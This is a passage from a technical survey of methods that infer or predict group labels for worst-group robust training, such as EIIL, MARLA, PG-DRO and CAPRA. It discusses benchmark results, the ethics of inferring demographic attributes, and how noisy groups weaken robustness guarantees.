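They tested this on images of handwritten digits in two colours, where shape served as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. Colour was spurious in one version and shape in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relied on it would score far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

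| Method | Receives the true environments | Test accuracy, colour spurious | Test accuracy, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL slightly outperformed IRM when colour was spurious, even though IRM had the true environments, but it did far worse than ERM when shape was spurious. Its training accuracy was 72.5% in the first case and 74.0% in the second, close to the 75% that a rule based on shape would achieve, so it presumably used shape both times. ERM and Learning from Failure apparently relied on colour both times, and only IRM did well in both cases.

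Lin and colleagues' remedy, also called ZIN, requires an auxiliary variable $Z$ for each example, such as the time or place of recording. It divides the data by $Z$ in the way that makes the model's features look least stable, then trains the model to use features that remain stable under that division. For this to identify the right features, $Z$ must meet two conditions:

- Once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, $Z$ must provide no further information about the label: $P(Y \mid X_v, Z) = P(Y \mid X_v)$. Otherwise some division by $Z$ would make the invariant features look unstable too.
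- For every spurious feature, some division by $Z$ must change how well that feature predicts the label. Otherwise the feature would pass as invariant.

Lin and colleagues prove that their conditions for identification are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. If colour's match rate had drifted from 80% to 90% over a year, the date of each image would meet both conditions. A random number would meet the first but not the second. A hospital's name might fail the first if hospitals diagnosed the same signs differently. $Z$ doesn't have to identify the spurious feature, so it can be much easier to obtain than a group label.

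### Why the benchmarks favour these methods

The theorem does not rule out methods that add an assumption, usually that the spurious feature is easier to learn. If a network learns the background before the bird, a model stopped early will misclassify most images in which the two don't match, and its errors will identify the rare groups. Lin and colleagues attribute the success of Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL to this assumption. Similarly, some clustering methods assume that spurious features differ more between clusters than causal ones do.

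The assumption holds on Waterbirds and CelebA partly because Liu and colleagues picked datasets on which earlier work had found that spurious correlations caused poor worst-group performance. A hospital can't choose its data this way, so the assumption may fail there. Suppose a model has learned a genuine and obvious sign of a disease, and its remaining errors are faint cases and wrong labels. A method that treats those errors as a neglected group could make the model rely less on that sign, much as EIIL made a model stop relying on colour when colour was the right feature.

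### Group labels in model selection

Group-labelled validation data supply the information that the theorem shows to be missing. If one candidate model relies on the background and another on the bird, their validation WGA will show which is which. Selecting models this way can account for a large gain on its own. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists another team's result in which plain ERM reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA when its settings were chosen using group labels. Just Train Twice, also tuned with group labels, did no better on Waterbirds and only about three points better on CelebA.

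Tsirigotis and colleagues tried to do without group labels at every stage. They first train a network on images without class labels, then add a simple linear classifier that predicts the class from the network's features. They expect this classifier to rely on the spurious feature, so its prediction can stand in for the missing attribute. Crossing the true class with the predicted class gives $K^2$ cells for $K$ classes. Waterbirds has four, and the cell of waterbirds classified as landbirds should contain many of the waterbirds on land. They then train a second network with a correction for how often each class occurs with each prediction, so that it has to learn what the first classifier missed. They choose settings by validation accuracy averaged over the cells, or by accuracy in the worst cell if there are few classes.

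Without group labels for training or model selection, this method reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A related method that used group labels for validation reached 90.5% and 88.1%. Wang and colleagues also list XRM, which infers groups for Group DRO and reaches 88.1% and 89.1% without group labels. So label-free selection can work well when the spurious feature is the easy one to learn. But the training and the cells both depend on that assumption, and if it fails, the validation score will be higher for the wrong model.

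The same paper identifies a less obvious use of group information. Reweighting methods need at least one training example of every combination of class and attribute, because no weight can increase the influence of a group with no examples. To test this, the researchers used photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects, with shape as the class. Each shape appeared in only some colours during training but in all colours at test time.

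| Share of shape–colour combinations seen in training | ERM | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Tsirigotis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 50% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 67% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 83% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

These accuracies are averaged over all combinations. For ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice, they are close to the share of combinations seen in training, which suggests the models learned nothing usable about the rest. Even the true group labels given to Group DRO didn't help. Accuracy is much higher in the last column, which the researchers attribute to the initial training without class labels rather than to the inferred attribute, which they say remains hard to extract in this setting.

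### ProME and the labels in its last step

ProME (Wang et al., 2026) infers groups during training, without a separate reference model. After a short period of ERM, it computes each class's average feature vector, called the prototype. A training example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's. ProME splits the examples at the median margin and treats the halves as two environments. It continues training with a penalty on differences between them and saves several versions of the network. Finally, it fits a new last layer to each version on group-labelled validation data, much as DFR does, and keeps the version with the highest validation WGA.

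The margins do contain information about the groups. Only 5% of Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background, so even if a split at the median margin put all of them in the low-margin half, nine in ten images in that half would be ordinary. This limits the split's balanced accuracy in telling mismatched images from ordinary ones to about 0.76. ProME's split reached 0.74, which means that nearly all the mismatched images were in the low-margin half.

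But the inferred environments contribute little to the final result. In a controlled test on Waterbirds, removing the penalty lowered WGA from 78.9% to 73.0% before the new last layer, but afterwards WGA was 90.3% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. ProME's best scores are 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, which infers no groups. On CivilComments the lead is much larger, 78.7% to 70.1%. The inferred environments probably don't explain that lead, because the DFR figures come from other papers with their own protocols, and in a shortened run on CivilComments, four ways of training the network ended within 0.3 points of one another after the new last layer.

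### MARLA under three levels of group knowledge

Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), which corrects a trained classifier in the directions where its errors concentrate, without producing groups. They called it LEIA in an earlier version of the paper. The method takes a training set with class labels as input.

1. Train a model by ERM on 80% of the training set and hold back the other 20%.
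2. For each held-back example, find the probability $p$ that the model gives to the true class, and weight the example in proportion to $\exp(\gamma(1-p))$, where $\gamma$ is a setting.
3. Find the $k$ directions in which the features vary most under these weights.
4. Learn a small correction to the classifier's output that depends only on those $k$ directions, using the same weights.

The output is the original model plus the correction:

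$$f_{\text{MARLA}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ contains the original model's score for each class, $z(x)$ is the feature vector, $V_k$ holds the $k$ directions, and $A$ is the only part that MARLA learns. With $\gamma = 5$, an example at $p = 0.1$ counts about 55 times as much as one at $p = 0.9$. The ratio between any two examples' weights can't exceed $e^\gamma$, so a few wrong labels can't dominate as easily as they can in CVaR DRO. Retraining the whole last layer, instead of restricting the correction to a few directions, lowered WGA from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert.

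They tested MARLA and its rivals with no, partial and full knowledge of the relevant groups. They chose settings by worst-class accuracy when they had no knowledge of the groups, and by validation WGA over all groups when they had full knowledge. The table compares results from these two cases. GRACE is a registry of hospital patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. The full-knowledge scores for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI come from Liu and colleagues, so the comparison on those datasets is not exact.

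| Dataset | ERM, no knowledge | Just Train Twice, no knowledge | Just Train Twice, full knowledge | MARLA, no knowledge | MARLA, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 67.2% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
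| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice has a lower WGA than ERM on four of the seven datasets. The worst case is GRACE, where ERM already did well on every group, leaving little to gain. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, did even worse there, at 52.7%. A hospital that adopted either method because of its benchmark scores could have harmed the patients it meant to protect by making predictions for them less accurate.

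MARLA loses at most 2.2 points when the group labels are missing. This may be partly because worst-class accuracy is a good substitute for WGA on some of these datasets. Only 15% of CelebA's training images show blond hair, and the worst group, blond men, belongs to that rare class. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would not help when the model fails on a group within a common class. On CheXpert, MARLA's WGA was less than a point above that of the classifier retrained with balanced classes, and its average accuracy was about nine points below ERM's. Its advantage over class balancing was about 13 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. These results come from the paper that introduced MARLA and still need independent confirmation.

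With partial knowledge (one known attribute), MARLA had the highest WGA in six of nine tests, but knowing one attribute gave it no clear advantage over knowing none. On CheXpert, its WGA was about 73% when either race or gender was known, slightly below the 75.3% it reached with neither. Some other methods again scored below ERM, such as AFR on CivilComments (about 38%, compared with 48.0% for ERM). On GRACE, Learning from Failure scored 39.7% when age was known, compared with 91.3% with no group labels. Such a large drop from adding information suggests that its training is very unstable on these data.

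MARLA also shares the main weakness of the older methods, because it treats a low probability on the true class as a sign of a neglected group. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels and poor calibration can also produce low probabilities. Like DFR, the correction can't supply a feature that the network never learned, and it can't help a group absent from the held-back data.

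## Building groups from predicted semantic axes

A developer who suspects that a particular attribute causes a model to fail can name the attribute, list its possible values and use a second model to predict the value for each image. The developer then doesn't have to infer groups from the first model's errors. A semantic axis is an attribute with a fixed list of values, such as image quality (good, fair or poor). A proxy group is a group based on these predictions instead of recorded metadata.

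### What naming the attribute adds

The predictor receives only the image, so its output can't contain anything about the patient that the image lacks. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and class labels alone can't show which features are spurious, so that information has to come from outside the training data. Here it comes from the person who chooses the attribute and from the labelled data used to build the predictor.

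For example, a developer who chooses colour as the axis for Lin and colleagues' coloured digits is treating colour as the spurious feature. If the groups cross predicted colour with the class label, Group DRO will train the model to rely less on colour. But if shape is the spurious feature, the same groups will make the model worse, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the pooled data.

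The labelled data determine what each value means. For example, human graders decide which images have "fair" quality, and a predictor can reproduce their judgements only if it has learned from examples of them or from some substitute.

The attribute also has to affect the image. A chest X-ray doesn't show a patient's insurance, so a predictor of insurance could only use features that correlate with it, and would group patients by those features instead. Naming one axis also doesn't help with failures on another, such as the presence of a pacemaker, which was missing from Bissoto and colleagues' metadata.

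### Group labels from a small labelled sample

The most direct construction trains the predictor on the few examples that have group labels. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use the group-labelled validation set for this, or only 5% of it, which is about 60 images on Waterbirds and 988 on CelebA. Their method, PG-DRO, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples to predict the attribute, which is the background for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA.
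2. Use it to estimate the probability $\hat{P}(e \mid x_i)$ of each attribute value $e$ for every training image $x_i$.
3. Combine these probabilities with the known class labels, and train a new model to minimise the loss of the worst group.

The third step differs from ordinary Group DRO because an image can belong partly to several groups. Its membership of group $g$ is

$$\hat{Q}(x_i)_g = \begin{cases} \hat{P}(e \mid x_i) & \text{if } g = (y_i, e) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

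and the objective weights each loss by this membership:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left\{\frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g}\sum_{i} \hat{Q}(x_i)_g\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}}\right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i \hat{Q}(x_i)_g$$

The last term in the braces is the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues introduced. If the classifier gives a photograph of a waterbird on a lakeshore a 60% chance of having a land background, a hard label puts the whole image among the waterbirds on land, while PG-DRO's soft membership counts 60% of it there and 40% among the waterbirds on water. PG-DRO becomes ordinary Group DRO when every probability is 0 or 1. With the same predictor, soft membership matched or slightly beat hard labels on WGA in all of Ghosal and Li's comparisons.

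With soft membership, the accuracy of the probabilities matters. Waterbirds has 1,057 training images of waterbirds on water. If the classifier gave each of them a 5% chance of a land background, they would add about 53 to the size of the waterbird-on-land group, which has 56 real members.

Ghosal and Li also tried a version that needs no labelled sample. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text so that matching pairs have similar features. CLIP compares each image with a short text $t_e$ for each attribute value, such as "male" and "female" for CelebA. The similarities $s$ then become probabilities:

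$$\hat{P}(e \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s(x; t_e)/T)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(s(x; t_{e'})/T)}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. CLIP's training text takes the place of the labelled examples, so the developer supplies only the names of the values.

The table shows how often each predictor assigned Waterbirds images to the correct group. The last column gives the share of images in the predicted waterbird-on-land group that would really belong there, calculated by applying these rates to the training set.

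| Labels behind the predictor | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Purity of predicted waterbird-on-land group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 95.1% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 97.1% | about 63% |
| 5% of validation set | 89.4% | 94.1% | 96.4% | 90.7% | about 35% |
| None (CLIP) | 97.3% | 88.6% | 83.9% | 98.3% | about 72% |

CLIP is least accurate on the two groups whose background doesn't match the bird, the groups that most need protection. The predictor trained on 5% of the validation set correctly identifies nearly all the waterbirds on land, but it also puts 9.3% of the waterbirds on water in that group. Waterbirds on water are 19 times as common, so the misplaced ones would outnumber the real members of the group by almost two to one. A predictor can therefore have high accuracy in every group even when most of the examples in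 the rarest proxy group don't belong there.

Another way to use a small sample is to spread its labels through clusters of similar images. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, tested this while compressing large training sets into a few synthetic images. They clustered the original images by raw pixels and gave each unlabelled image the most common known label in its cluster. On a set of face photographs, the largest accuracy gap between two groups within one class was 44.8 points with a standard compression method that ignores groups, and 15.7 with their own method when it had every group label. When their method had 75% of the labels and filled in the rest from clusters, the gap was still 34.6. Filling in labels worked much better on coloured digits, where the three gaps were 100, 14.7 and 18.2 points. A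 digit's colour is presumably much easier to infer from raw pixels than a demographic attribute of a face.

### Similarity to example images

Labelled examples don't have to come from the dataset at all. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, define an attribute by a small collection of images from any source. For an attribute with two values, their method, Concept DRO, works as follows:

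1. Train a model by ERM and use everything before its last layer to extract features $f(x)$.
2. Collect about 50 images for each attribute value, such as land scenes and water scenes. They don't need to contain birds.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the features of the two collections. Its coefficients form a vector $v$, the concept activation vector, which points from "water" towards "land".
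4. Compute the cosine similarity between $v$ and the features of every training and validation image:

$$s_i = \frac{f(x_i) \cdot v}{\lVert f(x_i) \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

5. Fit two overlapping bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) to these scores and assign each image to one of them. The curve with the higher mean is "land".
6. Cross the result with the class labels and run Group DRO. The inferred groups also replace the true ones when choosing between models.

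With images from the generator Stable Diffusion, the inferred groups on Waterbirds had an average precision of 76.3% and recall of 83.9%. Precision is the share of a predicted group that belongs to the real group, and recall is the share of the real group that the predicted group includes. On CelebA, average precision was 78.0% and recall was 78.5%.

These results depend on knowing a lot about the data. Yang and colleagues knew that the Waterbirds backgrounds were bamboo or broadleaf forest for land and oceans or lakes for water, so they prompted the generator for those specific scenes. When they used images from generic prompts instead, the final model's WGA fell from 88.5% to 53.1%, below the 62.6% they report for ERM. Concept DRO also relies on the ERM model having learned the attribute, because it computes similarity scores from that model's features. The model is likely to have learned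 the attribute if it is a strong spurious feature, but less so if the model fails on a group for some other reason.

### How CAPRA builds and uses its axes

PG-DRO and Concept DRO were tested with one attribute at a time, but a hospital may suspect that several matter. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) proposes CAPRA (Calibrated Proxy-Axis Risk Auditing), a method for medical images that handles several axes. It takes a large training set with class labels but no metadata, a much smaller calibration set with both, and a validation set.

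CAPRA uses one predictor per axis, either newly trained or obtained elsewhere, to score each possible value. The highest-scoring values become short text tags, such as an age of 55–64 or fair quality, and a first version of the diagnostic model is trained on the images and these tags.

The next step is calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities so that they match observed frequencies. For image $i$, axis $k$ and value $v$, the calibrated probability is

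$$q_{i,v}^{(k)} = (1-\lambda_k)\,\text{softmax}\big(s_i^{(k)}/\tau_k\big)_v + \lambda_k\, C_{k,\hat{v}_i,v}$$

The first part is temperature scaling, which divides the scores $s$ by a number $\tau_k$ before turning them into probabilities. A $\tau_k$ above 1 makes an overconfident predictor less confident. The second part comes from a confusion matrix $C$, which records how often each true value occurs when the predictor's top choice is $\hat{v}_i$. $\lambda_k$ sets the mix of the two parts.

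Suppose an axis has two values, good and poor quality, and the raw scores give an image a 90% chance of being good. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 75%. If 65% of the calibration images predicted to be good are actually good, an equal mix of 75% and 65% gives 70%.

CAPRA fits the temperature and the matrix by cross-fitting, which divides the calibration set into parts and calibrates each part with values fitted on the others. All images of one patient stay in the same part. Otherwise, a photograph of someone's left eye could help calibrate the prediction for their right eye, and the predictor would seem more accurate than it is for new patients.

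CAPRA then gives each prediction a reliability score, which is one minus its normalised entropy:

$$r_i^{(k)} = 1 - \frac{H\big(q_i^{(k)}\big)}{\log |\mathcal{V}_k|}, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}_k|$ is the number of values on the axis. The reliability score is 1 when the prediction is fully certain and 0 when all values are equally likely. With two values, a 0.9/0.1 prediction scores 0.53 and a 0.6/0.4 prediction scores 0.03. In the example above, calibrating the confidence from 90% to 70% would lower the score from 0.53 to 0.12. The score measures confidence, not correctness, so its usefulness depends on how well the predictions are calibrated.

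Each axis also receives a weight, which is its trust $u_k$ multiplied by its observed disparity $\Delta_k$, as a share of the total:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{u_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{j} u_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Trust reflects how well the predictor performed during cross-fitting. Disparity reflects how unequally the first diagnostic model performs across the values of the axis, ignoring values with very few examples. Suppose age has a trust of 0.6 and a disparity of 0.18, while quality has a trust of 0.9 and a disparity of 0.06. Multiplying trust by disparity gives 0.108 for age and 0.054 for quality, so age gets two-thirds of the weight even though the quality predictor is better. Li and colleagues found this pattern on BRSET, where quality had the highest trust but age had the highest disparity and weight.

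Finally, CAPRA computes a weight for each training example:

$$\hat{w}_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, r_i^{(k)}\, e_i^{(k)}$$

The excess risk $e_i^{(k)}$ is higher if the image probably belongs to a proxy group with a high loss. With the axis weights above, $\lambda = 5$ and an excess risk of 0.3 on both axes, an image with a reliability of 0.53 for age and 0.03 for quality would have a weight of about 1.55. Swapping the two reliabilities would give a weight of 1.29. CAPRA caps the weights so that no image can dominate, and divides them by their average in the batch. It then retrains only the final layers of the diagnostic model. A developer can instead pass the axes to another method, such as Just Train Twice.

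CAPRA calculates excess risk from a proxy group's loss instead of the image's own loss. A wrongly labelled image therefore doesn't gain weight just because the model predicts a different label, as it would in CVaR DRO. But an image whose predictions are close to 0.6/0.4 on every two-valued axis gets almost no extra weight, whichever group it actually belongs to, so CAPRA gives the least protection to patients whose attributes are hardest to predict.

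CAPRA also uses metadata to choose the final model. It considers the versions whose balanced accuracy on the validation set is within one standard error of the best, and picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy in the worst proxy group of the calibration set. CAPRA therefore uses the same small calibration set for calibration, trust scores, disparities and model selection. A final audit needs different patients, or its results will probably overstate the model's performance.

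### Why CAPRA doesn't cross the axes

Li and colleagues audit BRSET on seven axes: age, sex, camera, focus, illumination, image field and artifacts. Even with two values each, crossing them would make 128 groups, or 384 when crossed with the three grades of diabetic retinopathy (the eye disease in question). A calibration set of 500 images would contain an average of 1.3 per group, far too few to estimate a loss. If the axes stay separate, each value has about 250 images. CAPRA therefore looks for the worst value on any single axis:

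$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{k}\ \max_{v:\, \pi_{k,v} \ge \pi_{\min}} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(X), Y) \mid Z_k = v\right]$$

where $h$ is the diagnostic model, $Z_k$ is the predicted value on axis $k$ and $\pi_{k,v}$ is the share of images with value $v$. The threshold $\pi_{\min}$ excludes very rare values.

The drawback is that failures in a combination of attributes become harder to find. Suppose two binary axes divide the patients into four equal groups, with an error rate of 40% in one group and 10% in each of the other three. If the patients were split along either axis alone, the worse half would have an error rate of 25%.

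The formula doesn't cross the axes with the class label either, which matters a lot for spurious correlations. In the ERM results for Waterbirds, the model misclassified 27% of the waterbirds on land. But with the training set's proportions, the error rate would be only about 1% for all images on land, because nearly all of them show landbirds, and about 7% for all images on water. Judged by background alone, the model would seem to have a mild problem with water. Measuring balanced accuracy within each value of an axis, as Li and colleagues do in their audits, reduces this problem because it weights the rare and common classes equally.

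### How well the groups match real metadata

Li and colleagues compare CAPRA's groups with recorded metadata, but only on the axis with the largest failures in each dataset. This was age for BRSET, the lesion's location on the body for HAM10000, and the direction of the X-ray beam for CheXpert. They also test ExMap, which clusters heat maps of influential pixels, and a grouping based on images alone. The gap is the difference in performance, in percentage points, between the groups each method produces.

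| Source of groups | Agreement, BRSET | Agreement, HAM10000 | Agreement, CheXpert | Gap, BRSET | Gap, HAM10000 | Gap, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded metadata | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Images alone | 37.6% | 29.1% | 72.2% | 38.6 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| ExMap | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% | 36.3 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| CAPRA | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

On BRSET and HAM10000, CAPRA's agreement is more than twice that of either alternative. This result is useful but unsurprising, because only CAPRA had labelled examples of the axis. The figures don't show how well CAPRA predicts the remaining axes.

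The results on CheXpert are less favourable to CAPRA. Its groups agree with the recorded beam direction 70.5% of the time, slightly less than the groups based on images alone. Beam direction has two main values, so even a poor grouping can agree with it fairly often by chance. CAPRA does better on normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. It scores 0.43, compared with 0.33 for ExMap and 0.11 for images alone. Neither measure suggests that CAPRA's groups could replace the recorded beam direction.

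The gaps are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as better in their table, whereas researchers studying subgroup discovery usually count a larger gap as a success because it exposes a failure that the metadata had hidden. Li and colleagues take the second view elsewhere in the paper, where they present a 50.3-point gap in balanced accuracy between lesion locations on HAM10000 as a failure that CAPRA reveals.

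If predicted groups are to stand in for missing metadata, the best gap is the one closest to the gap between the true groups. CAPRA comes closest on BRSET and CheXpert, though it overstates both gaps by a factor of more than three. On HAM10000 it is the furthest away, with a gap of 10.8 points when the true gap is 33.4. A hospital that relied on that figure would miss two-thirds of the disparity, even though it looks like the best result in the table. Misassigned images could explain the understatement, since they mix well-served and badly served patients and make the groups look more alike.

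CAPRA needs fairly little metadata for calibration. Li and colleagues varied the amount on BRSET and found that most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, then levelled off. These percentages don't necessarily include the labelled data needed to train the axis predictors.

### The objection to predicting age, sex or race

Predicting a person's age, sex or race from a retinal photograph is more intrusive than predicting that the photograph is blurred, because it assigns them an attribute they may have chosen not to disclose. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study of practitioners, found that those who discussed inferring demographics had mostly inferred them for content, such as skin tone in images. They saw other uses as a risk to privacy and dignity, and one ruled out inferring race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. *Productionized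 Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes another risk, function creep, in which an organisation collects data to measure fairness and later uses them for something else, possibly to discriminate.

Dong and Wang (2026) examine the objection for gender in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. A wrong prediction misgenders someone, which is harmful in itself. Even a correct prediction treats gender as something outsiders can read from a face or a name, and a choice between "man" and "woman" leaves out nonbinary people. Dong and Wang accept these arguments and conclude that all gender prediction is to some degree illegitimate, meaning that it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender.

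Dong and Wang argue, however, that an illegitimate prediction can still give a valid measurement of discrimination. A recruiter who discriminates while reading CVs is reacting to the gender that a name suggests, so a prediction of perceived gender may measure the relevant attribute better than the applicant's own gender identity would. But such predictions don't work for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, whom the categories misdescribe. They would allow prediction only if it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative could, and only for an attribute defined as narrowly as the task permits. They restrict their argument to gender but think much of it may apply to race and age.

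Refusing to predict also has drawbacks. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) argues that organisations can't address disparities they can't see, and notes that US law requires some companies to collect sensitive data and forbids others to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) says that when labels are missing, an audit can no longer show who benefited from a change and who was harmed. Asking people directly is less intrusive, but the paper notes that labels may be missing more often for some groups than for others. Predictions have also had practical uses, and Dong and Wang cite one from 2013, when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used race estimates based on names and locations to detect disparities in car loans.

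Privacy technology can reduce the risk of misuse. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Pillai, 2024) describes a system that estimates LinkedIn members' race and ethnicity from their surnames and locations, together with a small survey in which members reported their own. Secure computation keeps the parties from seeing each other's data, and differential privacy adds noise to limit what the results reveal about any one person. These protections address concerns about exposure better than concerns about consent, since most members never agreed to the estimate.

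These defences also fit audits better than training, because an audit needs only totals for each group, while the training methods PG-DRO and Concept DRO predict "male" or "female" for every face in CelebA. Li and colleagues say that CAPRA's proxies for sensitive attributes are meant for auditing and robustness analysis, not for direct clinical decisions.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different axis. If tubes in the image explain an apparent difference between the sexes, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest, an axis for visible tubes would be less intrusive and closer to the cause. But this isn't always possible. On BRSET, five of CAPRA's seven axes describe the camera or the photograph instead of the patient, yet the largest failures were along the age axis.

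## How errors in the groups carry over into training

Proxy groups can be wrong because the developer predicts the right attribute with errors, or because the developer chooses an attribute that isn't the reason the model fails. Group-robust training usually becomes gradually less effective as prediction errors increase. If the attribute is wrong, training may not help at all, even if every prediction is correct.

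### How prediction errors dilute a small group

In the earlier worked example, the minority is 5% of patients, and model A's losses are 0.9 on the minority and 0.1 on the majority. Suppose a predictor has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it identifies 90% of the minority and correctly leaves out 90% of the majority. (These numbers are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 patients, 50 belong to the minority, and the predictor finds 45 of them. It also wrongly includes 95 of the 950 majority patients, so only 45 of the 140 patients in the proxy minority, or 32%, belong there.

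If the prediction errors are unrelated to the loss within each true group, the proxy groups have these losses:

$$L_{\text{proxy minority}} = 0.32 \times 0.9 + 0.68 \times 0.1 \approx 0.36$$

$$L_{\text{proxy majority}} = 0.006 \times 0.9 + 0.994 \times 0.1 \approx 0.10$$

The true gap is 0.8, but the visible gap is only about 0.25, so an audit based on the predictions would miss more than two-thirds of the disparity. The same calculation with other predictors shows that specificity matters far more than sensitivity when the group is small:

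| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of proxy minority that belongs there | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 34% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 95% | 49% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 99% | 83% | 0.66 |

Dilution also limits how much weight Group DRO can give the minority. If the algorithm puts all its weight on the proxy minority, real minority patients receive 32% of the total. That is much more than their 5% under ERM, but with the true groups they could receive up to 100%. The proxy groups can match the best solution for the true groups if it gives the minority a weight of 20%, and for a convex loss they then lead to the same worst-group loss. If that solution gives the minority 60%, training with the proxy groups will leave the minority with a higher loss than necessary.

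For example, a second model might have a loss of 0.38 on both groups. Group DRO with the true groups would choose the second model, because 0.38 is well below model A's 0.9. Group DRO with the proxy groups would choose model A, whose highest loss on those groups is 0.36.

Real prediction errors are often related to the loss, as with CLIP's lower accuracy on the mismatched Waterbirds images. In the worked example, suppose the five minority patients the predictor missed had a loss of 3 each and the other 45 averaged 0.67. The minority's average would still be 0.9, but the visible gap would shrink to about 0.17. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the 95 misplaced majority patients had a loss of 1 each and the rest of the majority had a loss of 0, the visible gap would be 0.96. Something similar might explain why CAPRA overstated the gaps on BRSET and CheXpert.

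### What theory guarantees for noisy groups

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, derive a limit on how misleading noisy groups can be. They study training with a constraint for each group, such as a maximum error rate. Let $g_j(\theta)$ be the amount by which a model exceeds the limit on true group $j$, and $\hat{g}_j(\theta)$ the amount for the noisy version of the group. Their Theorem 1 states that

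$$\text{if } \hat{g}_j(\theta) \le 0 \text{ and } TV(p_j, \hat{p}_j) \le \gamma_j, \text{ then } g_j(\theta) \le \gamma_j$$

Here $p_j$ and $\hat{p}_j$ are the distributions of examples in the true and noisy groups. $TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem applies to measures, including error rates, that differ by at most 1 between any two examples.

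The distance is hard to measure directly, so the researchers add a lemma. If the noisy group is the same size as the true one, the distance is at most the share of the true group's members who are mislabeled. That share is 10% in the worked example, but the lemma doesn't apply because the proxy minority contains 14% of the patients and the true minority only 5%. Since 68% of the proxy minority comes from the majority, the distance could be as high as 0.68. At 90% sensitivity, the sizes would match only if specificity were about 99.5%.

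Counting patients gives a tighter limit on the error rate, though still a loose one. If the model misclassifies 10% of the proxy minority, it gets 14 of those 140 patients wrong. All 14 could be real minority patients, and the model could also be wrong about the five that the predictor missed. That would be 19 errors among the 50 real minority patients, or 38%.

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to protect the true groups when group labels are noisy. The first requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within a distance $\gamma_j$ of the noisy group, where $\gamma_j$ must be large enough to include the true group. With $\gamma_j = 0.68$, this covers so many distributions that the model might have to give up a lot of accuracy. The second uses a small dataset with both true and noisy labels to estimate how often members of each true group appear in each noisy group. The constraint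 then has to hold for every assignment of examples that fits these frequencies, whereas PG-DRO's soft membership relies on a single estimate. In two case studies, both approaches protected the true groups better than treating the noisy groups as correct.

### Retraining a last layer with noisy labels
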